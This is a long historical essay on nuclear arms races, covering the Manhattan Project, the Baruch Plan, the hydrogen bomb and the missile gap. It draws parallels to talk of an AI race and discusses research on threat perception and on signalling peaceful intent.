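In 1909 people feared whoever had more dreadnoughts, but few feared the ships themselves. The atomic bomb caused both kinds of fear. Fear of a German bomb led refugee scientists to propose that Britain and the United States build one first, although Germany had given up the attempt by 1942. Many scientists later feared the weapon itself, and after the war they campaigned for international control. In 1946 the United States and the Soviet Union each put a plan before the United Nations. Each plan required the other side to give up its main advantage first, and neither government was worried enough about an arms race to accept that.

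### Building a bomb because Germany might

In December 1938 two chemists in Berlin, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann, split the uranium nucleus. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled Germany in 1933, saw that a chain of such splittings might power a bomb. He first tried to keep German scientists from learning more by asking physicists elsewhere not to publish, but a French group published its results in the spring of 1939. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) cites a later assessment by the researcher Katja Grace that Szilard's efforts at secrecy had limited or ambiguous success at best.

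Szilard then turned to the American government. He drafted a letter to President Roosevelt with help from other refugees, and Albert Einstein signed it in August 1939. Einstein warned that a single bomb, carried by ship, might destroy a whole port. His evidence about Germany was thin. The country had stopped selling uranium from the Czechoslovak mines it had seized, and the son of a senior German official, Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker, worked at a Berlin institute that was repeating American uranium research. Roosevelt set up a committee, which began with a budget of $6,000.

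A memorandum by two refugee physicists in Birmingham had more effect. Frisch and Peierls (1940), in *Frisch-Peierls Memorandum, March 1940*, admitted that quite possibly nobody in Germany had yet realised that a uranium bomb would work. But if Germany got one, they argued, no shelter could protect large numbers of people, and the best reply would be "a counter-threat with a similar bomb". They concluded that Britain should start production as fast as it could, even if it never meant to use the weapon.

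This argument for deterrence was made when no German bomb existed. It needs only the possibility of one, because facing Hitler without a bomb would be so bad. As in the game in the first section, a state facing so bad an outcome will hold back only if it is almost certain that its rival will too. German officials would have found the argument just as persuasive if they had known what the British were doing.

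Frisch and Peierls also underestimated how much uranium-235 a bomb would need, which made a German bomb look much easier to build than it was. They put the minimum at about 600 grams, whereas the Hiroshima bomb used about 64 kilograms of enriched uranium.

According to the American Nuclear Society's *The Frisch-Peierls memorandum* (2025), the memorandum was the first technical description of nuclear weapons to reach senior officials in either country, and it set off the British bomb programme. In 1941 the British passed their favourable findings to the Americans, and Roosevelt approved a full effort that October. The following year the US Army took charge of what became the Manhattan Project. Politicians now often invoke that name for AI, but Gibbons, in *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (2026), thinks the comparison misleads them.

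### Why the work went on without a German threat

An American intelligence mission called Alsos followed the Allied armies through Europe to find out how far German physicists had got. It reached Strasbourg in late November 1944, where its chief scientist, Samuel Goudsmit, read papers that Weizsäcker had left behind and concluded that Germany had no bomb and no prospect of building one soon. The German army had decided early in 1942 that a bomb would come too late for the war, and only a small research programme remained. The laboratory at Los Alamos opened in 1943, so the Allies did most of their work after the rival they feared had given up trying to build a bomb.

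The fear of a German bomb was reasonable in 1940. German scientists had discovered fission, and Germany had good physicists and access to uranium. The fear was mistaken, but it was hardly threat inflation, because almost no evidence was available either way. Secrecy on both sides sustained it, since neither could see whether the other had stopped.

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist who worked on the bomb in Liverpool and then at Los Alamos, had joined for the reason Frisch and Peierls gave. In a 1985 essay, excerpted in *leaving manhatten project* (Miller, 2005), he recalled convincing himself that only an Allied bomb could stop Germany from using its own. He never imagined that the Allies would use theirs, even against the Germans. With hindsight he thought deterrence would have failed against Hitler, who, from his bunker, might well have ordered the destruction of London.

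In *Rotblat Account*, Joseph Rotblat describes a dinner in March 1944 at which General Leslie Groves, the head of the Manhattan Project, said that the project's real purpose was to subdue the Soviets. Thousands of Russians were dying every day fighting Germany, and Rotblat felt that Groves's aim betrayed an ally. When he learned late in 1944 that Germany had abandoned its bomb project, he asked to leave, and he sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve. Security officers had compiled a file accusing him of spying for the Soviet Union. He could show that much of it was invented, but they still forbade him to tell colleagues why he was going. The Nuclear Museum's *Joseph Rotblat’s Interview* describes him as the only scientist to leave the project for moral reasons.

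Rotblat asked colleagues why they had stayed. The most common answer was curiosity about whether the bomb would work. Others hoped it would shorten the war with Japan and save American lives, and some feared for their careers. But Rotblat thought most scientists had no moral qualms and were content to let others decide how to use their work.

The officials in charge had never aimed only at Germany. In May 1943 the committee overseeing the project was already discussing a Japanese naval base as the first target. In March 1945 James Byrnes, who ran wartime economic policy, warned Roosevelt that Congress would investigate if so much money produced nothing. Work sped up after the Allies learned from documents captured at Strasbourg that Germany had no bomb, which suggests that fear of Germany was not the main thing sustaining the project. That fear explains why the Allies started in 1940 and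 1941 much better than it explains why they continued in 1945.

### From fear of Germany to fear of the bomb

The Danish physicist Niels Bohr was worrying about the next arms race while the race with Germany still seemed real. According to *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021), he urged Churchill in May 1944 and Roosevelt in August to tell the Soviet Union about the bomb and open talks on controlling it. Bohr left the meeting with Roosevelt believing he had made an impression, but Roosevelt came away wondering whether Bohr was a security risk. Churchill thought Bohr was close to "mortal crimes".

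By June 1945 Germany had surrendered, and scientists at the project's Chicago laboratory were asking how the bomb would affect the peace. A committee that included Szilard and was led by James Franck, a German refugee and Nobel laureate, sent the government a forecast. The committee argued that a nuclear arms race would begin no later than the morning after the first demonstration that such weapons existed, because scientists everywhere knew the basic physics and the United States could not buy up all the world's uranium. It estimated that other countries might need three or four years to overcome the American head start, and eight to ten to draw level.

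The Franck committee opposed a surprise attack on Japan. If the United States built the bomb in secret and dropped it without warning, the committee argued, other countries would find it hard to trust that it wanted to abolish such weapons. The committee recommended showing the bomb to representatives of the Allied countries in a desert or on a barren island. It claimed only that this would leave a better chance of an agreement, not that it would prevent an arms race.

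Four physicists who advised the government on the bomb's use, including J. Robert Oppenheimer, the director of Los Alamos, replied that they saw "no acceptable alternative to direct military use". Scientists in Chicago were divided. In July the director of the laboratory there asked 150 of them what they preferred. Fifteen percent chose whatever use would be most effective militarily, 46 percent chose a military demonstration in Japan followed by a new chance to surrender, and 26 percent chose a demonstration in the United States with Japanese observers. The rest wanted no military use in that war.

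Szilard also drew up a petition, and 70 scientists in Chicago signed the final version of 17 July. They wrote that they had once feared an atomic attack on the United States, but that the defeat of Germany had removed that danger. They asked President Truman not to use the bomb unless Japan had refused detailed, public terms of surrender, and warned that the first country to use it might begin an era of devastation. Groves delayed the petition, and it did not reach Truman before the bombing of Hiroshima on 6 August.

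Some officials moved in the same direction. Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, had wanted the Soviet Union to liberalise its government in return for atomic cooperation. By September 1945, shortly before he retired, he was proposing a direct agreement in which the Soviets would refrain from building a bomb, and the West would share peaceful uses of atomic energy and promise not to use its own bombs. Byrnes, by then secretary of state, expected the bomb to strengthen his bargaining position with the Soviets. When it did not, he adopted a plan for international control, and at a conference in Moscow in December Stalin agreed to a United Nations commission on atomic energy.

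### Frightening the public

Once the bomb was public, scientists set out to explain it, and many thought fear would help. Harold Urey, a Nobel laureate who had worked on separating uranium, published "I'm a Frightened Man" in *Collier's* magazine in January 1946 and told readers he was writing to frighten them too. In March, Einstein, Bohr, Oppenheimer, Szilard and others contributed to a short book, *One World or None*, which sold about 100,000 copies. In one chapter the physicist Philip Morrison, who had inspected the ruins of Hiroshima, described what a similar bomb would do to Manhattan. The book argued that no defence would work and no secret would last, so only international control could make anyone safe.

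The historian Paul Boyer concluded in *By the Bomb's Early Light* (1985) that this campaign made the public more receptive to the opposite policy. People who had learned to dread an atomic attack could decide that the safest course was to own more bombs than the Soviet Union and to oppose communism everywhere.

Surveys are consistent with Boyer's view, though they cannot prove it. The figures for 1945 and 1947 come from Zaidi and Dafoe.

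| Date | What Americans told pollsters |
|---|---|
| September 1945 | About 70% did not want to share the secret of the bomb; 90% thought the United States could not keep it for long |
| October 1945 | 67% wanted the great powers and other countries to agree never to use atomic bombs in war; 17% supported control through the UN Security Council |
| 1947 | A majority thought the bomb made war less likely, and a majority was willing to start an atomic war |
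| October 1947 | About 60% thought the Soviet Union was already making atomic bombs in quantity |

Many people favoured an agreement when the question did not mention inspectors or the loss of American bombs, but far fewer wanted to give an international body control. In the summer of 1946 the social scientists Leonard Cottrell and Sylvia Eberhart surveyed people before and after the American bomb tests at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. Most of those interviewed accepted that other countries would get the bomb, but few said they worried about it much. The campaign had spread the facts about the bomb more widely than alarm about it. That June, ten months after the first shock of horror, The Spectator (1946) was already urging somebody to keep the question before the public.

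None of these surveys compared people the scientists had reached with people they had not, so Boyer's causal claim is hard to test. The timing of changes in opinion is better evidence. Support for international control dropped sharply among both the public and officials after newspapers reported in February 1946 that Soviet spies had been stealing atomic secrets in Canada and the United States. The bomb was as destructive as before, but the Soviet Union looked much more threatening. Fear of the bomb seems to have persuaded people that it mattered, but fear of the Soviet Union seems to have had more influence on what they wanted done about it.

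### The Acheson–Lilienthal report

In January 1946 Byrnes asked a committee under his deputy, Dean Acheson, to work out an American position. David Lilienthal, who had run a large public power authority in Tennessee, led the committee's consultants. Oppenheimer taught them the physics and wrote much of the plan, which the State Department published in March.

The consultants began by rejecting a treaty that relied on inspection alone. Mines, refineries and reactors can all be used to produce either electricity or bombs. If countries could own them, inspectors would have to judge what each country intended to do with its material and watch every stage for signs of diversion. The consultants proposed an Atomic Development Authority under the United Nations, which would own all uranium mines and carry out all "dangerous" activities, meaning those with military uses. Any country running its own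 uranium mine would then be breaking the treaty, whatever it said the uranium was for.

The authority would also do its own research, including on weapons. According to an article from Los Alamos National Laboratory, this was because inspectors who did not keep up with the science might fail to recognise a new threat.

The authority would spread its plants among many countries, so that if the system broke down and governments seized whatever was on their soil, none would gain a decisive lead. Countries could still run civilian reactors on fuel that the authority had "denatured" by mixing it with another isotope to make it useless for bombs. Other scientists and Groves soon attacked this part of the plan. The consultants had admitted that a country with enough skill could reverse the process, and denaturing has never worked as they hoped.

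Control would come in stages. The United States would first share information, then transfer material and plants, and would give up its bombs last. The consultants did not say when the United States would stop making new bombs, or whether the authority would destroy the existing ones or keep them. They said nothing about punishing violators because they did not want to suggest that they mistrusted the Soviet Union.

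### What Baruch changed

Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a 75-year-old financier whom conservatives in Congress trusted, to present the plan. Baruch refused to be a "messenger boy" for other people's ideas. In his speech to the UN commission on 14 June, reproduced in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), he warned that failure would make everyone "the slave of Fear". He also said that the terror a weapon creates had never stopped people from using it, and he wanted punishment to stop them instead.

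OSTI's *international control*, a US government history, treats enforcement as Bernard Baruch's only major change to the Acheson-Lilienthal report. Zaidi and Dafoe find others, including a survey of Soviet resources at the start. Five days after Baruch presented his plan, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, answered with his own.

| | Acheson–Lilienthal report | Baruch Plan | Gromyko Plan |
|---|---|---|---|
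| **International authority** | Owns all mines, refineries and dangerous plants | Owns or manages dangerous activities; private firms can mine and refine | None that owns anything; one UN committee exchanges information and another oversees the treaty |
| **Inspection** | Supports international ownership | Begins with a survey of raw materials | Few details at first |
| **Sanctions** | Left open | Swift and certain punishment, which no country can veto | Each country punishes violators under its own laws; the Security Council veto remains |
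| **Order of concessions** | American information first, bombs last | Soviet resources revealed early, American bombs given up last | American bombs destroyed within three months of the treaty taking effect |

Baruch spent much of his effort on the veto, which lets any of the five permanent members of the Security Council block its decisions. According to Time's *international faces to the sun*, most of the American press liked his speech, while delegates privately called the veto clause unrealistic. Acheson and the columnist Walter Lippmann thought the clause was pointless, because if a great power broke the treaty and began making bombs, the others could respond with anything up to war, and a Security Council vote would hardly affect what they did. But Baruch had told the American public that the clause was essential, which made it hard to trade away.

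The order of concessions mattered more. Henry Wallace, Truman's secretary of commerce, wrote that the Soviet Union had only two bargaining advantages, which were that the Americans did not know how far its scientists had got or how much uranium and thorium it had. Baruch's plan would make it disclose both at once, and the United States would then decide whether to continue. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a "hidden U.S. veto", because the United States could stop after the early stages, having learned a great deal and given up little.

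### The Soviet objections

*Pravda*, the Soviet party newspaper, asked why the United States could keep making bombs during most of the process. On 1 July 1946, about two weeks after the talks began, the US Army and Navy exploded a bomb over a fleet of target ships at Bikini.

Soviet officials also distrusted any authority under the United Nations, where the United States and its allies had a majority. Dmitrii Skobel'tsyn, a physicist who advised the Soviet delegation, expected the Americans to control such an authority in practice. An inspector who could find every mine and plant could also give the United States their locations as bombing targets.

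This last fear had some basis. Several American generals wanted to attack the Soviet Union before it had a bomb, and some writers soon argued for this publicly. But Truman was not planning such a war. At the end of 1946, the United States had only about seven atomic bombs and poor information on targets. Secrecy may have made the danger look larger than it was. Even American war planners did not know how many bombs there were, and one plan from that January assumed 196.

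Gromyko's plan was just as one-sided, because the United States would have destroyed its arsenal before anyone could check whether the Soviet Union was building one. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* describes documents from Stalin's files which show that Soviet officials knew their position looked weak. Skobel'tsyn warned in October that the Soviet Union seemed to oppose verification altogether. In November the foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, proposed adding permanent international control with special inspection bodies, and Stalin approved. The control would have operated within the Security Council system, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

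The commission adopted Baruch's proposals in December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The Security Council could not put them into effect against Soviet opposition.

### Why the plan failed

Some scholars blame the American terms for the plan's failure. Hatz reports that, according to the RAND researcher Benjamin Boudreaux and his colleagues, the Soviet Union rejected the plan as an attempt to lock in American dominance. Historians largely agree that Baruch did not try hard to get a deal. He and his advisers thought his plan was the most the United States could safely offer, and they were content with no agreement, which would leave the country ahead for decades. By mid-1946 the administration was negotiating mainly so that the Soviet Union would take the blame for failure.

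This shows that the Americans never made their best offer, but not that Stalin would have accepted a better one. He had launched a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945, ten months before Baruch spoke, and he did not seem to fear either the bomb's effects or an arms race. Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given up his own bomb. He added that Stalin understood that Truman would not give up his. The second remark weakens the idea that Stalin would have built a bomb whatever the Americans did, because it implies that his decision depended partly on what he expected of them.

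Distrust was also growing. The two governments quarrelled over Poland, Germany, Iran and Turkey, and the spy scandal came just before the American plan. In 1947 even Oppenheimer asked the new American delegate to withdraw from the talks. But Zaidi and Dafoe consider inspection the fundamental problem. Even if each side had known the other's motives perfectly, inspection thorough enough to reassure the United States would have exposed the Soviet Union to attack and opened a closed dictatorship to foreigners.

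In the game from the first section, verification can make one side more willing to agree and the other less willing. Suppose that inspectors give the United States early warning of cheating, which raises its payoff from 0 to 1 when it alone holds back. It will then hold back only if it thinks the chance of Soviet restraint is above one half. If the same inspectors reveal Soviet targets, the Soviet payoff for holding back alone falls from 0 to −4, and the Soviet Union will hold back only if it thinks the chance of American restraint is above six-sevenths.

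Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that several causes were each enough to make the plan fail. In their view, clearer thinking and better procedures in Washington would not have saved it, though very different circumstances might have, such as Stalin's death in 1945, equal military strength, or leaders who were much more afraid of an arms race. They acknowledge that they rely mostly on American sources because historians have written less about the Soviet side. Their verdict still seems right, mainly because the inspection problem would have remained under fairer terms. But the American terms gave Moscow a good reason to refuse, so nobody learned whether it would have refused fairer ones.

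Overconfidence also reduced the fear of a race. In September 1944 two senior science administrators, Vannevar Bush and James Conant, had told Stimson that other countries could catch up within four years. After the war Groves usually said it would take them twenty. He thought that the Soviet Union lacked both industrial skill and good uranium ore, and that the United States could corner the world's supply. He kept the effort to corner it secret, so few people could challenge his estimate. Yet the Soviet economy of 1946 was about fourteen times the Manhattan Project's cost of about $1.9 billion, according to a rough calculation by the researcher Carl Shulman for Zaidi and Dafoe. The American government had overestimated the German bomb programme and now underestimated the Soviet one, and it knew very little about either.

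### The hydrogen bomb

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb on 29 August 1949, four years after its crash programme began. The date fitted the forecasts of Bush, Conant and the Franck committee. The programme had been helped by information from Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos who spied for the Soviets.

Some American scientists and politicians now wanted a crash programme to build a hydrogen bomb, or "super", which would draw most of its energy from fusion and could be hundreds of times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb. Nobody yet knew how to make one. The Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency in charge of American nuclear weapons, asked its General Advisory Committee for advice. Oppenheimer chaired the committee, whose members included Conant and the physicists Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi. At the end of October all eight members present opposed the crash programme.

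They objected partly to the weapon itself. Six of them wrote that a bomb with no limit on its power might become "a weapon of genocide", and that the United States should never build it. They also argued on strategic grounds that an American programme would not deter the Soviets from starting their own, and that if the Soviets ever used a hydrogen bomb, the United States could retaliate about as effectively with its large stock of atomic bombs. They thought that by holding back, the United States could set some limit to total war and so reduce people's fear.

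Fermi and Rabi called the weapon evil "in any light", but they made American restraint depend more on what others did. They suggested inviting other countries to join a pledge not to develop it. The problem of inspection had defeated the plans of 1946, but this pledge would need little inspection, because a country would have to test the bomb and others could detect the explosion from outside.

Three of the five atomic energy commissioners sided with the advisers against building the hydrogen bomb, but fear of the Soviet Union prevailed. The Joint Chiefs of Staff argued that it would be intolerable for the Soviet Union to have the bomb and the United States not to. Senator Brien McMahon, who chaired the congressional committee on atomic energy, told Truman that catastrophe was all but certain if the Soviets got it first. On 31 January 1950 Truman met Acheson, Lilienthal and the secretary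 of defense for about seven minutes. According to Lilienthal, Truman asked whether the Russians could build the bomb, was told they could, and said that the United States had no choice.

Truman asked whether the Soviets could build a hydrogen bomb. Like the British officers who assessed the Persian railways in 1903, he seems to have passed over the case in which neither side built, which Fermi and Rabi had asked him to explore. He was right that the Soviets could build the bomb. A Soviet team that included the physicist Andrei Sakharov had been working on one since 1948, and Sakharov later wrote that Stalin would have taken American restraint for a trick or a sign of weakness.

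If Sakharov was right, a pledge would probably have failed. Even so, Herbert York, a physicist who had directed an American weapons laboratory, argued in *The Advisors* (1976) that the United States didn't have to hurry. He thought it could have waited for evidence of a Soviet test and still caught up before the Soviets gained any useful advantage, because its atomic arsenal was so much larger. The United States tested a full-scale device in November 1952. The Soviets exploded a smaller bomb with some fusion fuel in August 1953 and one with a design similar to the American one in November 1955. The two countries' combined arsenals grew from more than 100 bombs in 1949 to more than 10,000 by 1959.

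## The bomber gap and missile gap, and why threats are overestimated

The Soviet Union had an atomic bomb by 1949, sooner than most American officials had expected. Over the next decade, American analysts twice overestimated how quickly Soviet forces would grow. From 1955 they forecast that the Soviet Union would soon have far more long-range bombers than the United States. From 1957 they forecast a Soviet lead in intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs), which can carry a nuclear warhead from one country to the other in about half an hour. Neither lead appeared, but the United States built hundreds of bombers and missiles partly because it expected to fall behind.

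### The bomber gap

In July 1955 foreign attachés at an air show near Moscow counted 28 new jet bombers, which NATO called Bisons. According to the usual account there were only 18, and ten of them turned round out of sight and flew past again. Nobody in Washington knew how many Bisons the Soviet Union was making, so analysts based their estimates on what they thought the factories could produce, much as the British Admiralty had done with German shipyards in 1909.

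The results went into National Intelligence Estimates, forecasts that the CIA and the intelligence branches of the armed services wrote together, with dissents in the footnotes. In 1955 the agencies estimated that the Soviet Union would have several hundred heavy bombers by about 1960, and in August 1956 they raised the figure to about 800. In the spring of 1956 Senator Stuart Symington, a Democrat who had been the first secretary of the air force, held hearings on American air power. General Curtis LeMay, who commanded the American bomber force, testified that the Soviets would overtake it within a few years. Congress gave the air force about $900 million more than President Eisenhower had asked for.

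In July 1956 the U-2, a spy plane that flew too high for Soviet fighters to reach, began crossing the Soviet Union. Its photographs of bomber bases in the west of the country showed no Bisons. The CIA also concluded that Soviet factories were building fewer aircraft than it had assumed, and the estimates fell in 1957 and again in 1958. In 1960 the Soviet Union had fewer than 200 heavy bombers. The United States had more than 500 B-52s, and over a thousand medium bombers that could reach Soviet targets from overseas bases or by refuelling in the air. It eventually built 744 B-52s.

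The analysts had inferred what the Soviet government wanted from what its factories could build. But the Bison bomber could not fly to the United States and back, and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, preferred missiles. He recalled in his memoirs that he had dismissed the designer's suggestion that the plane land in Mexico after an attack.

### Sputnik and the missile gap

On 21 August 1957 the Soviet Union tested an ICBM, the R-7, over its full range. On 4 October it used a rocket of the same type to launch Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. The United States first tried to launch a satellite in December, but the rocket blew up on the pad.

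Between the two launches, a committee under the lawyer Rowan Gaither reported to Eisenhower. He had asked it about fallout shelters, but it had widened its study to all of nuclear strategy. The Gaither Report warned that by 1959 Soviet missiles might be able to destroy most American bombers on the ground. It proposed increasing the number of planned American ICBMs from 80 to 600 and spending an extra $44 billion over five years, which was more than a full year's defence budget. More than half of the money would go to shelters. Eisenhower rejected most of the proposals, but the *Washington Post* published the report's main findings in December.

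Official forecasts of Soviet missiles rose quickly and then came down as evidence accumulated.

| Estimate | Soviet ICBMs |
|---|---|
| December 1957 | First 10 by mid-1959 at the latest; 500 two or three years later |
| August 1960, air force view | About 200 by mid-1961 |
| August 1960, CIA view | About 150 by mid-1961 |
| August 1960, army and navy view | About 50 by mid-1961 |
| September 1961 | 10 to 25 launchers already in place |
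| Soviet launchers at the one operational base, September 1961 | 4 |

The 1957 forecast described what the Soviet Union could do if it gave missiles the highest priority. In speeches and newspaper columns, people presented this possibility as a prediction.

Khrushchev encouraged Americans to overestimate the Soviet missile force. In 1959 he claimed that a single Soviet factory had produced 250 missiles with hydrogen warheads in a year. He had actually decided to build only a few R-7 intercontinental missiles and wait for a better design, because the R-7 was enormous, took many hours to prepare for launch and needed a huge, exposed pad. His son Sergei later recalled asking how he could make such claims when the country had only two or three missiles. Khrushchev answered that the Americans would not attack if they believed him. His bluff, made out of fear of the United States, gave the Americans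 a reason to build more missiles.

The American armed services tended to give estimates of Soviet strength that favored their own budgets. The air force, which would own most of the new missiles and bombers, gave the highest figures, while the army and navy, which competed with it for money, gave the lowest. Symington, who accused the administration of complacency, got some of his figures from Thomas Lanphier, a former aide who had become a vice-president of Convair, the company that built the Atlas ICBM. None of this proves that anyone lied, because when the evidence allowed anything from 50 missiles to 200, each service could sincerely believe the estimate that suited it.

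John F. Kennedy had warned of a missile gap since 1958, and he made it an issue in the 1960 presidential election. Eisenhower doubted that the gap existed but would not reveal the photographs that made him doubt it. Kennedy inflated the threat mainly by sounding too certain, since his claim was not far from the official forecast. Even the CIA expected the Soviet Union to have about three times as many ICBMs as the United States by the middle of 1961.

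### What the cameras found

U-2s flew over the Soviet Union only about two dozen times before the Soviets shot one down in May 1960. The photographs showed a missile test site but no operational bases. They covered too little of the country to rule out bases elsewhere, so an analyst who expected hundreds of missiles could say the planes had not found them yet.

Satellite photographs settled the question. In August 1960 an aircraft caught a capsule of film from Corona, a secret American reconnaissance satellite. The mission had photographed more Soviet territory than all the U-2 flights together. By the summer of 1961 Corona had covered most of the places where the railways and terrain would have allowed an ICBM base, and that September American intelligence cut its estimate of the Soviet force to between 10 and 25 launchers. The air force's intelligence chief dissented, putting it at about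 50.

Daniel Ellsberg, who advised the government on nuclear war plans in those years, gave a lower figure in his memoir *The Doomsday Machine* (2017). *Why policy makers should beware claims of new ‘arms races’*, in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, quotes him as saying that the 1961 estimate found exactly four Soviet ICBMs, at Plesetsk in northern Russia, against about forty American ones. The declassified estimate gives the wider range, which still puts the United States ahead, but the Soviet Union did turn out to have four launchers at Plesetsk.

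In February 1961, two weeks after taking office as Kennedy's secretary of defense, Robert McNamara told reporters that there was no missile gap, and the White House disowned the remark. In October his deputy, Roswell Gilpatric, said in a speech that the United States could do at least as much damage after absorbing a Soviet attack as the Soviet Union could do by striking first.

### Building after the gap had gone

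The United States had only a few dozen ICBMs when the September estimate appeared, so nearly all of its missile build-up came after the gap had been disproved. Kennedy had sped up the programmes in March 1961 and did not slow them down. By 1967 the country had 1,054 ICBMs, 1,000 of them Minuteman missiles in underground silos, and 656 missiles on 41 submarines.

Some of Kennedy's advisers thought a few hundred Minuteman missiles would be enough, while the air force had asked for as many as 3,000. The journalist David Halberstam reported that when Kennedy asked McNamara why he wanted about a thousand, he said it was the smallest number he could take to Congress without getting murdered. In 1967 McNamara said publicly that the United States had more weapons than it needed and would have built fewer with better information about Soviet plans. Fear of a Soviet lead helps to explain why the programmes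 began on such a scale, but the bargaining between McNamara, Congress and the air force explains much better why they reached 1,000 missiles.

The Soviet Union had about 200 ICBMs in 1964, caught up with the United States around 1969, and had about 1,600 built or under construction by 1972. In the spiral model, this was a reaction to the American build-up, and the timing fits, because Moscow ordered its large programmes after the Americans had announced their lead. But the Soviet Union kept building after the American total stopped rising in 1967. Its missile designers and armed forces had interests of their own, and Leonid Brezhnev, who replaced Khrushchev in 1964, was more willing to pay for what the generals wanted. The American build-up probably made the Soviet one earlier and larger, though nobody can say by how much.

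American forecasts then erred the other way. In 1974 the strategist Albert Wohlstetter reported that the Soviet Union had nearly always deployed more missiles than secretaries of defense had predicted in forecasts published in the 1960s. Analysts who in 1957 had expected the Soviet Union to build everything it could had become slow to believe that it would try to match the United States.

### Whether overinsurance was reasonable

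The main defence of the American build-up is that a missile force takes years to build, so the United States could not wait to see what the Soviet Union had deployed. The Soviet Union was a closed country that had tested an ICBM first, and its leader boasted of mass production. If extra missiles cost 1 unit and being caught without them would do 20 units of damage, buying them makes sense whenever the chance of needing them is above 5 percent. A government could therefore think the gap unlikely and still buy missiles as insurance.

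This is a good argument for some of what the United States did between 1957 and 1961, but a weaker one for what followed, because the chance of a near-term Soviet lead fell sharply in September 1961. The calculation also leaves out the Soviet response. If the purchase leads the Soviet Union to build more, and that costs the United States another 2 units, the chance has to be above 15 percent to justify the purchase. Some kinds of insurance also provoke less than others. The Gaither committee was right that bombers crowded onto a few bases were vulnerable, however many missiles the Soviet Union had. Dispersing the bombers, keeping some on alert and putting missiles on submarines protected the American ability to retaliate without making a first strike on the Soviet Union much easier, so these steps looked less threatening than a thousand accurate missiles on land.

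In their *Bulletin* article, Haydn Belfield and Christian Ruhl call the missile gap a mistaken "sprint". They argue that the United States rushed to build ICBMs it did not need for deterrence, and so hastened the arrival of a world in which a president has only minutes to respond to a warning of attack. They compare this sprint with the Manhattan Project, though they think the scientists of 1942 were right to go ahead given what they knew. Before accepting that a race exists, they advise collecting better intelligence and listening to dissenters, as the Eisenhower administration might have listened to the army and navy. They wrote partly in response to talk of an AI race with China. Software may be harder to count than missiles, and they cite the engineer Missy Cummings, who points out that a country can fake progress in AI and lead others to spend heavily on copying something that does not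 work.

The warning is sound, but the article overstates what caution could have achieved in the 1950s. The United States had made ICBMs a top priority by 1955, two years before Sputnik, and the Soviet Union was developing its own regardless. Better intelligence would probably have led to fewer missiles, and perhaps slightly later ones.

### Feeling strong and feeling threatened

Soviet secrecy does more to explain why American forecasts were uncertain than why they were too high. To explain the overestimates, some political scientists have studied how people judge threats. In a 2025 study, Caleb Pomeroy tested the idea that people who feel their country is powerful see more danger than people who feel it is weak. Most theories of international relations would predict the opposite. Pomeroy reasons that powerful people depend less on others, so they give others less attention and rely more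 on gut feeling and existing beliefs. Those habits tend to make a rival look worse.

In July 2021 he asked 880 adults in Beijing to imagine leading a country whose neighbour was about to acquire a nuclear bomb. All of them read that the neighbour had a 10 percent chance of eventually attacking with nuclear weapons. Some, chosen at random, read that their own country was much more powerful and had a 90 percent chance of destroying the nuclear programme if it attacked. The others read that the two countries were about equal and that an attack on the programme had a 10 percent chance of success. Those who imagined leading the more powerful country rated the threat 0.25 points higher on a scale from 0 to 10, and the difference was larger among people who already believed that other countries had aggressive intentions towards China.

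He ran a longer version with 1,434 American adults in May 2024 and added a group whose imaginary country was much weaker than its neighbour. The people leading a powerful country agreed more strongly than this group that the neighbour had aggressive intentions, by 0.24 points on a seven-point scale. Their support for attacking the nuclear sites was also higher, by 1.21 points on a ten-point scale.

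The effects on threat perception are small, about 3 or 4 percent of the scale. The effect on support for an attack is larger but harder to interpret, because the powerful country also had a 90 percent chance of success, compared with 5 percent for the weak one. Someone calculating coolly would also prefer an attack that was likely to work. The same problem affects one of his measures of intuitive thinking, agreement that risky military action now would be better than possible losses later.

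Two other kinds of evidence relate more directly to governments. Pomeroy reanalysed interviews from 2020 with 245 members of the Russian elite, including officials, legislators, officers and journalists. Those who thought Russian power had grown under Putin were more likely to see the United States, NATO and Ukraine as threats. He also used software to measure which words tended to appear near each other in 300 volumes of Cold War American foreign policy documents, about 142 million words. Terms for American strength were more closely associated than terms for American weakness with terms for Soviet, Chinese and Vietnamese hostility. A 1962 memorandum to Kennedy described the Soviet Union as militarily inferior in almost all circumstances, then listed a series of growing Soviet threats.

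Both findings are correlations. Russians who believed their government would have heard from it both that Russia was strong again and that the West was hostile. American officials comparing the two arsenals would naturally mention their own strength and the Soviet threat in the same passage.

In four studies, including an experiment that put people under time pressure and a case study of Ronald Reagan, Brian Rathbun, Pomeroy and Kertzer found that intuitive thinking favours the deterrence model of a rival and that careful thinking tends towards diplomacy. The deterrence model therefore comes more easily to people in a hurry, but it can still be correct.

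### Why reassurance often fails

A mistaken fear would not last long if a peaceful state could easily show that it was peaceful. The political scientist Andrew Kydd argued in 2005 that a peaceful state can always do this, however little the other side trusts it, by making a concession small enough for a peaceful state to risk but large enough that an aggressor would refuse to make it.

Yoder and Haynes (2020), in *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*, tested this at Purdue University with 321 people, nearly all undergraduates, who played a two-round game for money. A computer made each player "benign" or "hostile". In the second round, a benign player earned $1 if both players cooperated, 67 cents for exploiting a partner who cooperated, 33 cents if neither cooperated and nothing for cooperating alone. A hostile player earned the most by exploiting the other. Players knew their own type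 and the chance that their partner was benign, which was one third, one half or two thirds. The first round had the same pattern of payoffs, but its stakes ranged from one fifth of the second round's to twice as much.

With these payoffs, a benign player should cooperate in the second round if the chance that the other player will cooperate is above one half. This threshold is lower than the two thirds in the first section's stag hunt.

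Kydd's mechanism worked in the direction he predicted. When the first-round stakes were lowest, benign players made fewer than 60 percent of the cooperative moves, so a cooperative move revealed little. When the stakes were highest, benign players made nearly 85 percent of the cooperative moves, but few players risked cooperating. Pairs of benign players did best at intermediate stakes.

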